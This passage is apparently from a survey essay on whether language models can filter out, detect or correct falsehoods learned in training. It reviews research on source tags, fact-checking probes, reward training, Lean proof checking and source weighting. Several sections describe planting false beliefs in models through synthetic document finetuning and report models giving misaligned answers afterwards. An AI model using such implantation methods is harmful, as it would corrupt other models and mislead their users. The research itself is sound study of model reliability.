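These models are all small, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, where a program can list every possible error. Krestnikov also tried paragraphs from Wikipedia, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the training text. Given the true and altered versions of a new paragraph, the models chose the true one only 46 to 49 percent of the time, so they did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. He could not list the possible errors for random substitutions and drew no conclusion about them.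 He makes no claims about commercial models, which have far more parameters and learn from far more varied text.

The variety of ordinary text probably helps. Anyone can refute a(b + c) = ab + c by trying it with numbers, since 2 × (3 + 4) is 14 while 2 × 3 + 4 is 10. Krestnikov added this kind of conflict by making some problems serve as checks on others. The smallest models then preferred the right answer in 71 percent of pairs, up from 47 percent, and models with 86 million parameters did so in 60 percent, up from 51 percent. He measured this only by comparing pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that small networks can make some use of the conflicts an error creates.

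### Whether training learns whom to trust

A false belief can be common on forums and rare in textbooks. If a model learned during training that textbooks are more reliable, it could give the textbook answer even when the false one appeared more often in its training data.

The main evidence that this can happen comes from experiments first reported in 2023. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. The training text also defined many of the aliases. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source.

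Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. If a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen. A definition with the unreliable tag might identify an alias as Socrates, while the answers said that the person with that alias had lived in the United Kingdom.

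The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterward, it answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. Since the tags were random strings, the model must have learned from the earlier training to treat them differently. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability from how well its statements fit the other data.

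Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were sometimes wrong. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it and absorbed the definitions that agreed with the questions and answers. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones. A person may likewise believe a mistake in a very reliable newspaper.

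It is not clear how the model does this. The researchers found some evidence that, after the first round of training, adjusting the parameters to fit a definition with the reliable tag tended to improve answers about that person more than fitting one with the unreliable tag. They also trained probes to detect which tag the person's definition had carried while the model was answering a question, but the probes failed with the usual word order. The tag probably affects how much the model learns from the definition, and the model probably does not look up the source when it answers. That might satisfy an externalist, but an internalist wants the model to have a reason for its trust that it can examine later, and it would have none.

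When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of trust. They could not explain this, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two rounds of training. In pretrained models of different sizes, the effect became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers had expected this because the task relies on facts about famous people that smaller models may not know. They also found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a simple number task. All of their data were artificial, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

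Developers can also label sources explicitly. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) put a short label before each document when training models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Another language model wrote the labels, which described where each document came from, what kind of text it was, and how long its content was likely to stay valid. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, news and community pages full of discussion and opinion were the most common, while academic and government pages were relatively rare. Counting every document equally therefore gives a lot of weight to people who post often.

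They then put different labels in front of questions from TruthfulQA, a 2022 test that is now mostly of historical interest. The test showed that models of the time often repeated popular misconceptions.

| Label before the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Personal opinion on the social network X | 34.75 |
| Discussion on Reddit | 35.35 |
| No label | 36.61 |
| Official documentation | 37.89 |
| Official list of frequently asked questions | 40.39 |

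The scores rise in the order we would expect, though the whole range is less than six points. None of the labels marked a source as reliable, so the model had to learn from the documents what usually follows each label. It may have learned that official pages contain fewer misconceptions, or only that they are written in a careful style, and copying that style would help on a test where the popular answer is usually wrong. Li and colleagues favor the first explanation, but the scores are compatible with both.

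Large models have also been trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model trained with a line before each text that gives its type, language, subject area and source. The stated reason is that the line makes the text easier to predict, so the model learns faster. A model could improve its predictions this way by learning to expect conspiracy theories on conspiracy sites.

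Labels can also help when two sources disagree and both are right. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model that followed the majority of documents would give everybody the American answer. For *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, and named the country in the prompt. With 3 billion parameters, a model trained on labelled articles switched between the two countries' answers in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 21.4 percent for one trained on the same articles without labels. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent. The gains are small, and the questions did not test whether labels help a model decide which source to believe.

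Models also favour some sources over others when they see those sources only in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models favour governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from the less credible source can reverse this.

In all of this work, the model can judge a source only by how well it fits the rest of the text. In the experiment with tags, the questions and answers served as the standard. If they had all been false in the same way, the model would have learned to rely on the tag that agreed with them and to discount the accurate one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility in this way, since plenty of text seems to support them. The drug manual with the wrong conversion is a harder case because most of its doses are right, many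 other documents agree with it, and its publisher may have an excellent record. A model that had learned to rely on good sources would be more likely to absorb the manual's 40 wrong doses than one that had not.

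## Whether a trained model can find a falsehood it was taught

A model that learned a wrong drug dose in training might later discover the error if the dose conflicted with other things it had learned. This is hard to test with natural errors because nobody has a list of the falsehoods a model has learned. Researchers therefore plant a falsehood in a model and test whether the model can find it.

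### How to plant a falsehood

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing the model has learned |
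| Events before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Absurd claims | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers started with a description of several paragraphs of a world in which the claim was true, including reasons for the claim and its consequences. Another language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not keep bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, then trained it on the mixture with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. This method is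 called synthetic document finetuning.

One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F. To test whether the model had merely learned to repeat the figure, the researchers gave it tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers. The trained models applied most of the planted claims in such tasks, although they used the absurd ones less in practical work. The false law of gravity, for example, affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

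This depended on how varied the documents were. When the researchers used paraphrases of the original description instead, the model repeated the claim about as readily when asked directly but applied it much less in the indirect tasks.

### Asking the model to look for it

The researchers then told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning barely reduced how often they gave the false answer. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion protections. After the warning, a model trained on documents in which the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent still answered that it had passed "according to verified information". When the false claim appeared only in a prompt, the same warning made the model much more likely to give the true answer.

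The trained models ignored a general warning that one of their beliefs was false, which may be excusable, since a person given the same warning would have little reason to give up any particular belief. They also resisted more specific challenges. When asked to find the error in a text that contained the planted claim, they usually failed unless the claim was absurd. In debates, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the trained models often defended the claim with details from the synthetic documents. When the researchers cited a real fact that conflicted with the claim, the models tended to answer vaguely that the matter was more nuanced, and continued to accept both the fact and the claim.

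Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. They varied the number of steps from 0 to 30, asked it to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to use a set number of tokens. None of this consistently weakened the planted beliefs. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes, then concluded that 450°F was best. It switched between the true and false claims in at most a tenth of its reasoning texts, and on the more plausible claims those switches were usually from the truth to the falsehood.

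These experiments stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Current models can reason usefully for much longer, so they might do better. Slocum and colleagues also point out that developers may not have trained models to question their own beliefs. Larger models in the families they tested held the planted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

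Some models could name the subject of the planted claim when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. Apparently they had detected that the subject was unusually prominent in their training, not that the claim was false. Mixing in web pages and putting a short marker before each synthetic document nearly removed this ability. Asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs worked better, but the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, a clue that an ordinary error in a corpus would not usually come with.

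Evidence in the prompt had a much larger effect. The models often accepted the true version when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of it. But a search result supporting the falsehood also persuaded the original model, which had never been trained on that falsehood, so these results are better evidence that models defer to search results than that they can recognise an error.

### Labels that training ignored

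*Believe It or Not* tested the effect of putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The warning said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false statements. Both versions weakened the absurd beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily identified them as false.

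The training loss helps explain this, since it penalizes a bad prediction equally with or without a warning. A network could reduce its loss by learning that documents with this warning give 450°F, without changing its output elsewhere. But the loss doesn't require it to limit the change to those documents.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the documents with conversations. Each conversation started with an instruction that described the false claim and told the model to pretend it was true. After this training, the model no longer treated the claim as true once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

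Rewriting the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference to what the model believed. This is less encouraging than the result of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with source tags, in which the model absorbed more from sources that agreed with its other data.

### Falsehoods that did not take hold

Tests with absurd claims show that training cannot make a model believe every claim. The model taught an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, the models did not reliably choose the absurd one. Teaching absurd claims also took more documents. For one such claim, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80 to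 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 different documents instead of using 40,000.

Before planting any false claims, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability explained close to 60 percent of the variation in how well the planting later worked. So what a model has already learned offers some protection against a new falsehood.

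Probes of the models' internal states gave mixed results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The absurd claims were again the main exception. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. Because some planted claims were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting recent synthetic training.

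These probes picked out most of the planted falsehoods, but they failed on all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. Where they succeeded, that does not prove the model disbelieved the claims. One probe relied partly on features associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal or unusual something is, and those features may only reflect how the documents were written. As with probes for a model's ordinary mistakes, someone who already knew the right answers had to train these probes.

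Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found clearer signs that a model can retain the truth after training on falsehoods. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on short wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards the model wrote wrong answers of the same kind, but when it had to choose between a right and a wrong option, it still gave the right one a higher probability.

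In a second experiment, the researchers taught models false versions of 12 recent events by training them on two sets of answers written by a model. They had told that model simply to assert the false version for one set, and had given it a coherent story in which the false version was true for the other. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. A probe showed that the coherent story usually left the trained models representing the false version as truer than the real one, while the bare assertions left more of the original belief in place.

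The more a model still represented the truth while stating the falsehood, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, meaning answers that showed harmful aims or values. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment, but their evidence is mostly a correlation, and they did not test synthetic document finetuning. Still, the results show that a model can repeat a falsehood without fully adopting it, in which case it still has a representation of the truth that could expose the error.

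### Checking a claim against everything else

These results show that a model can partly check a claim it was taught against the other things it has learned. A falsehood is harder to train into the model and easier to detect when it conflicts with more of them. The model cannot compare a claim about gravity with a falling object, but it has learned a great deal about orbits, tides and satellites that fits an inverse square law and conflicts with an inverse cube law. A false vote total in Kansas conflicts with little besides reports of that vote.

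Training documents can weaken this check by including explanations that support the false claim. A bare claim that cakes bake at 450°F conflicts with ordinary ideas about burning, but the synthetic texts explained that the heat produces a dark crust and a fast, even rise. Slocum and colleagues found that making the documents more consistent with a world in which the claim was true strengthened the model's belief much more than making them look realistic did. Training therefore taught the model the false claim and also changed some of the beliefs that might have exposed it.

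Coherence also does not favour the truth as such. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that a model cannot distinguish a correct update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what the model has learned. If every physics text in the corpus had taught an inverse cube law, the true law would be the one the model failed to learn. The audit is only partial because it measures how well one part of the corpus fits the rest.

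### What a model registers as false

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how training on a falsehood affects a model's internal response to it. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim, then put claims in the prompt and examined each model's internal states just after it processed them.

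The researchers used a Jacobian lens, a fitted formula that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, even if the model never prints them. At each layer, they took the ten most strongly indicated tokens and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count over the middle layers, out of a possible 10.

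| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A false claim | 0.534 |
| Original | A true claim | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | False claims planted in other copies | 0.324 |

A trained model thus showed about as few signs of falsity for the false claim it had been taught as the original model showed for a true claim. For claims planted in the other copies, there was about one falsity word for every three readings. Training left the model able to flag other false claims but removed the flag from the one it had been taught.

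The measure is indirect, because a word like "wrong" can be active for reasons other than disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case training had changed how the models represent falsity, and got similar results. They also found that the original model, which had the highest readings for false claims, almost never maintained one when challenged.

The fall from 0.534 to 0.324 suggests that learning one falsehood also made the models somewhat worse at recognizing others. Another test also suggests this. The models were asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 in the original model to 0.343 in the trained ones, although the training had nothing to do with most of these things. The trained models remained just as confident that real things were real.

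### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

A model's answer to a direct question may not reliably predict how it will use a fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on true statements in the same format, then used both sets of models in a guessing game.

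The game has eight cards, each with the name of a city. A simple program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the card that best fits the answers. It can still pick the right card if one answer is wrong. The program's rule is fixed, so its choice depends only on the model's answers. The table gives average results for five of the eight models.

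| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital, after true training | Game picks false capital, after false training | Game picks right capital, after true training | Game picks right capital, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
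| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

In all eight models, training on false capitals made the false capital the preferred direct answer at least 95.8 percent of the time. But it raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Much of the original knowledge evidently survived and still affected the answers to the game's questions.

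Some games ended with a city that was neither the true nor the false capital. Four of the seven questions separate Paris from Berlin. If the model answers two of them as if the capital were Paris and two as if it were Berlin, and gets the other three right, a third card always fits the answers as well as those two do. The planted falsehood can therefore cause a wrong choice that looks unrelated to it.

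False training could also affect a model's decisions even when the model answered the direct question correctly. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games.

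Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage in one model by training it on true statements. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but in the game its answers led the program to the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected by chance. Models that had received the same correction without any false training scored 88.4 percent. The corrected model's answers rarely led the program to the old falsehood, but they had become close to random.

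This happened when false statements had replaced true ones in the training data. When the researchers instead added false statements beside the true ones, the corrected models still picked the right card 82.7 percent of the time, and they did better than the comparison models in some runs and worse in others. The severe result comes from three runs, and in other model families correction worsened play even in models that had never learned the falsehood. Correction can restore an answer without restoring the decisions that depend on it, but how often this happens is unclear.

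In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, models used planted claims widely. The difference may come from the training text. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements about capitals, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents that worked out a claim's consequences. When they compared these documents with paraphrases, they found that the less varied text mainly changed direct answers.

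### Errors that nobody planted

Of these experiments, the one closest to an ordinary error used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

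The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183, while others gave numbers such as 133 or 13. In another experiment, the model still reported arson arrests in 58 percent of answers after training on passages that gave the correct number but called the charges "arrests for arson". Someone who searched the model's output for 183 would miss much of the error, as would a model that checked only the number.

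Planted claims are in some ways harder to find than ordinary errors. The synthetic documents agree with one another by design, and the model learns them last. Popular mistakes usually appear in a corpus alongside corrections and complaints, which gives a model more conflicts to detect. The experiments on scattered and consistent errors suggest that training can reduce some of these mistakes before anyone looks for them.

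In another respect, ordinary errors may be harder to find, because the model may never have learned the truth. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F has usually learned about 350°F first, and some trace of that may survive. But if the only source for a drug dose is a widely copied manual that gets it wrong, the model never learns the right dose. The closest match among the planted claims is those about events after the end of the training data, since the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The stricter probes detected none of these. But many of them already seemed plausible to the original model, partly because the researchers had chosen surprising real events and planted the claim that they never happened. The probes may therefore have failed as much because of the choice of claims as because of the training.

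None of these experiments inserted an error during the original pretraining of a large model, so they cannot show how well a false belief would withstand scrutiny if the model learned it along with everything else. The results on coherence nevertheless suggest that a model has a chance of catching errors that conflict with the rest of its training data. If the manual's faulty conversion made doses a thousand times too large, they would conflict with much of what people have written about tablets, injections and poisoning, but doses only 10% too large might conflict with nothing else in the corpus.

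## What checks from outside the training data can correct

If a manual lists drug doses that are 10 percent too large, someone may have to measure the drug's effects to find the error. Language models can now make some checks of this kind by searching the web, running programs and submitting proofs to a checker. But some tools only return what the model would have produced without them.

### What a tool has to add

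Suppose an AI agent suspects that a bakery's plan for a new oven is risky, and consults a tool named "risk expert". The tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers "High risk". The agent's software records this answer as a tool result, just as it would record a thermometer reading, and the agent cites it as evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that nothing has happened to make the claim better supported. In their view, a step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has independently shown to be correct. They divide tools into three classes:

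- *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report on the state of the world.
- *Computations*, such as sorting and filtering, derive results from observations.
- *Generators*, such as language models, produce new claims, which should not count as observations.

One paper proves that if software treats all tool results alike, an agent's claims can end up supporting themselves. This result follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions, and the paper applies it only to systems that ignore the differences between tools.

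Replacing the second model with a better one can help, although they hold that it cannot. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of the questions and are right on 94 percent of those. If one is a copy of the other, they always agree and are still right only 80 percent of the time. A second model can therefore add support, but only to the extent that its errors are independent, and two models that learned their doses from the same manual would give the same wrong doses.

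Some outside checks can confirm only what was recorded, not whether the record is correct. For example, a query to a town register accurately returns what the clerk wrote about a councillor's birth, but the clerk could have made a mistake.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, uses a small component called the kernel to check every step. If a model had learned the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c and used it in a proof, the kernel would reject that step, however many training documents contained the rule.

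On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Claude's training data presumably influenced which ideas it tried, but the correctness of the finished proof does not depend on that data. The certificate has four parts:

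1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The first part needs human judgement, because Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed, though it would not accept a proof of it.

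A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 mathematical results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated it, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume it did.

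The Riemann hypothesis was a safer case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof. Experts had examined that statement, and two programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem. By contrast, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

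The checker can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof because Kumar used a week-old version of nanoda with a different bug.

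Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers add much, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that users should keep both programs up to date. They disagree about how likely two programs are to fail on the same proof, which is similar to the question of whether two models make the same errors.

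The bugs led Joachim Breitner to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the community used it a few months later to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had helped to produce that proof, and had also written con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel had checked the soundness proof, and other people's checkers also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the check was not circular.

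Con-leche's soundness proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software used to build and run con-leche may contain bugs, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from bugs. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem itself depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians make similar assumptions in most of their work, and these assumptions are far weaker than assuming that a corpus is mostly true.

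A certificate does not explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers human readers a 265-page draft guide that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements but does not yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language. A certificate also does not show that a written proof is correct when a model has translated it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the model may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof can be valid while the written one has a mistake. An externalist can be satisfied with a process that almost never accepts a false theorem. Hila's standard requires reflection on the reasons, and although they are all in the 17 million lines, hardly anybody has reflected on them.

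The main limitation of a proof checker is that it can only establish whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions it is given. If the correct dose of a drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram but someone enters the manual's figure of 11 as an assumption, Lean will confirm that a 70-kilogram patient needs 770 milligrams.

### Feedback from results

When developers reward a model in post-training for programs that work, they train it to produce what works, even when something else is more common in its corpus. Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents give 450°F for a cake and the other 100 give the correct temperature, 350°F, so the model assigns 350°F a probability of 0.1. If someone bakes a cake at each temperature the model suggests and gives a reward of 1 when it comes out well, the expected reward is highest when the model always answers 350°F.

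Developers often also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If the reward is R and the weight of the penalty is β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(R/β). *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard formula. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.6, the odds of 350°F rise by a factor of 5.3, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.37, so the model would still usually give the wrong temperature. With β = 0.1, the probability rises above 0.999.

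The model also has to produce the right answer before anyone can reward it. If 350°F starts with a probability of 0.001, it has a 6 percent chance of appearing in 64 attempts.

The formula contains the reward and the pretraining loss contains the documents, but neither contains the truth. What a model learns from the reward therefore depends on what earns it. Suppose developers test a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by checking only that it turns 350 into 177. A program that subtracts 173 passes, though it turns 450 into 277 instead of 232. More tests would catch this error. They would not help with a dose calculator if the developers copied the expected answers from the faulty manual, because the tests would then reject a correct program. Tests provide independent evidence when the expected results come from calculation or measurement.

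When a model is rewarded for answers that people approve of, it relies on the raters instead of the corpus. A rater who looks up the drug's dose in the manual will reinforce any error there, which a pharmacist who has measured the drug's effects could correct. Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Guo and colleagues tested the effects of such rewards by training a small model on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers. Some questions came with a hint from a source that was right about 47 percent of the time, and others with a hint from a source that was right 25 percent of the time, no better than chance. The model was rewarded equally for following either source. After training, it followed the better source more often, but still followed the useless one substantially. This shows that rewards can create misplaced trust, but not that they did so in any commercial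 model.

### Documents read at the time of answering

A model that can search the web still has to choose which pages to rely on. Models can learn something about which sources are reliable during training, but they do not always use it.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. For example, an encyclopedia article put an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a fan-fiction story put it at $9.5 billion. They included a web address with each document and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows the range of failure rates across different sources for three of the models.

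| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an untrustworthy source has the answer | 37–71% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Give the better source's answer when two sources disagree | 3–29% | 10–34% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the worse source | 5–67% | 20–79% | 41–87% |

The models had some ability to tell good sources from bad. They could correctly identify the better sources when asked, and they performed much better when they had a good source for comparison. But they often copied a bad source when it was all they had. All of these models are now out of date.

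*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they use. It covered more than a million trials with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In each trial, a model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated some quantity, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported a figure with impossible statistics. For example, the analyst might report that 75 percent of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 percent. With that many customers, the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million customers.

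When asked to review this claim by itself, all six models identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. (They did much worse on a marketing claim whose flaw takes specialist knowledge to spot, and they criticised valid claims as well.) To see what happened when the models combined sources, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

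An influence of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82 percent and the analyst claimed 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included a remark that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, but the model then estimated 52 to 55 percent, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

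This was typical. When the analyst disagreed with all the others and described a sound method, adding impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones. In the customer example, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12 to 29 percent of trials. Even when they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst roughly half to three quarters of the time.

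Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence without the checklist and with it.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
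| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

They conclude that the checklist made models sceptical of everything instead of helping them discriminate. The figures are somewhat more encouraging, since the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. But a user who could write such a checklist would already know what was wrong with the source.

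They suggest that training causes this. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model can predict text well by treating technical language as a sign of quality, without checking the numbers. The graded post-training they examined made models more sensitive to how a method was described but did not teach them to check the statistics.

Models can also put too much weight on advice that comes with an explicit warning. Guo and colleagues gave two small models multiple-choice questions with four options. They told the models which option a predictor had chosen, how often the predictor was right, and that it otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Without this advice, the models chose the predictor's option about 49 percent of the time on average. The second column below shows what Bayes' rule requires if a model starts at 50 percent.

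| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

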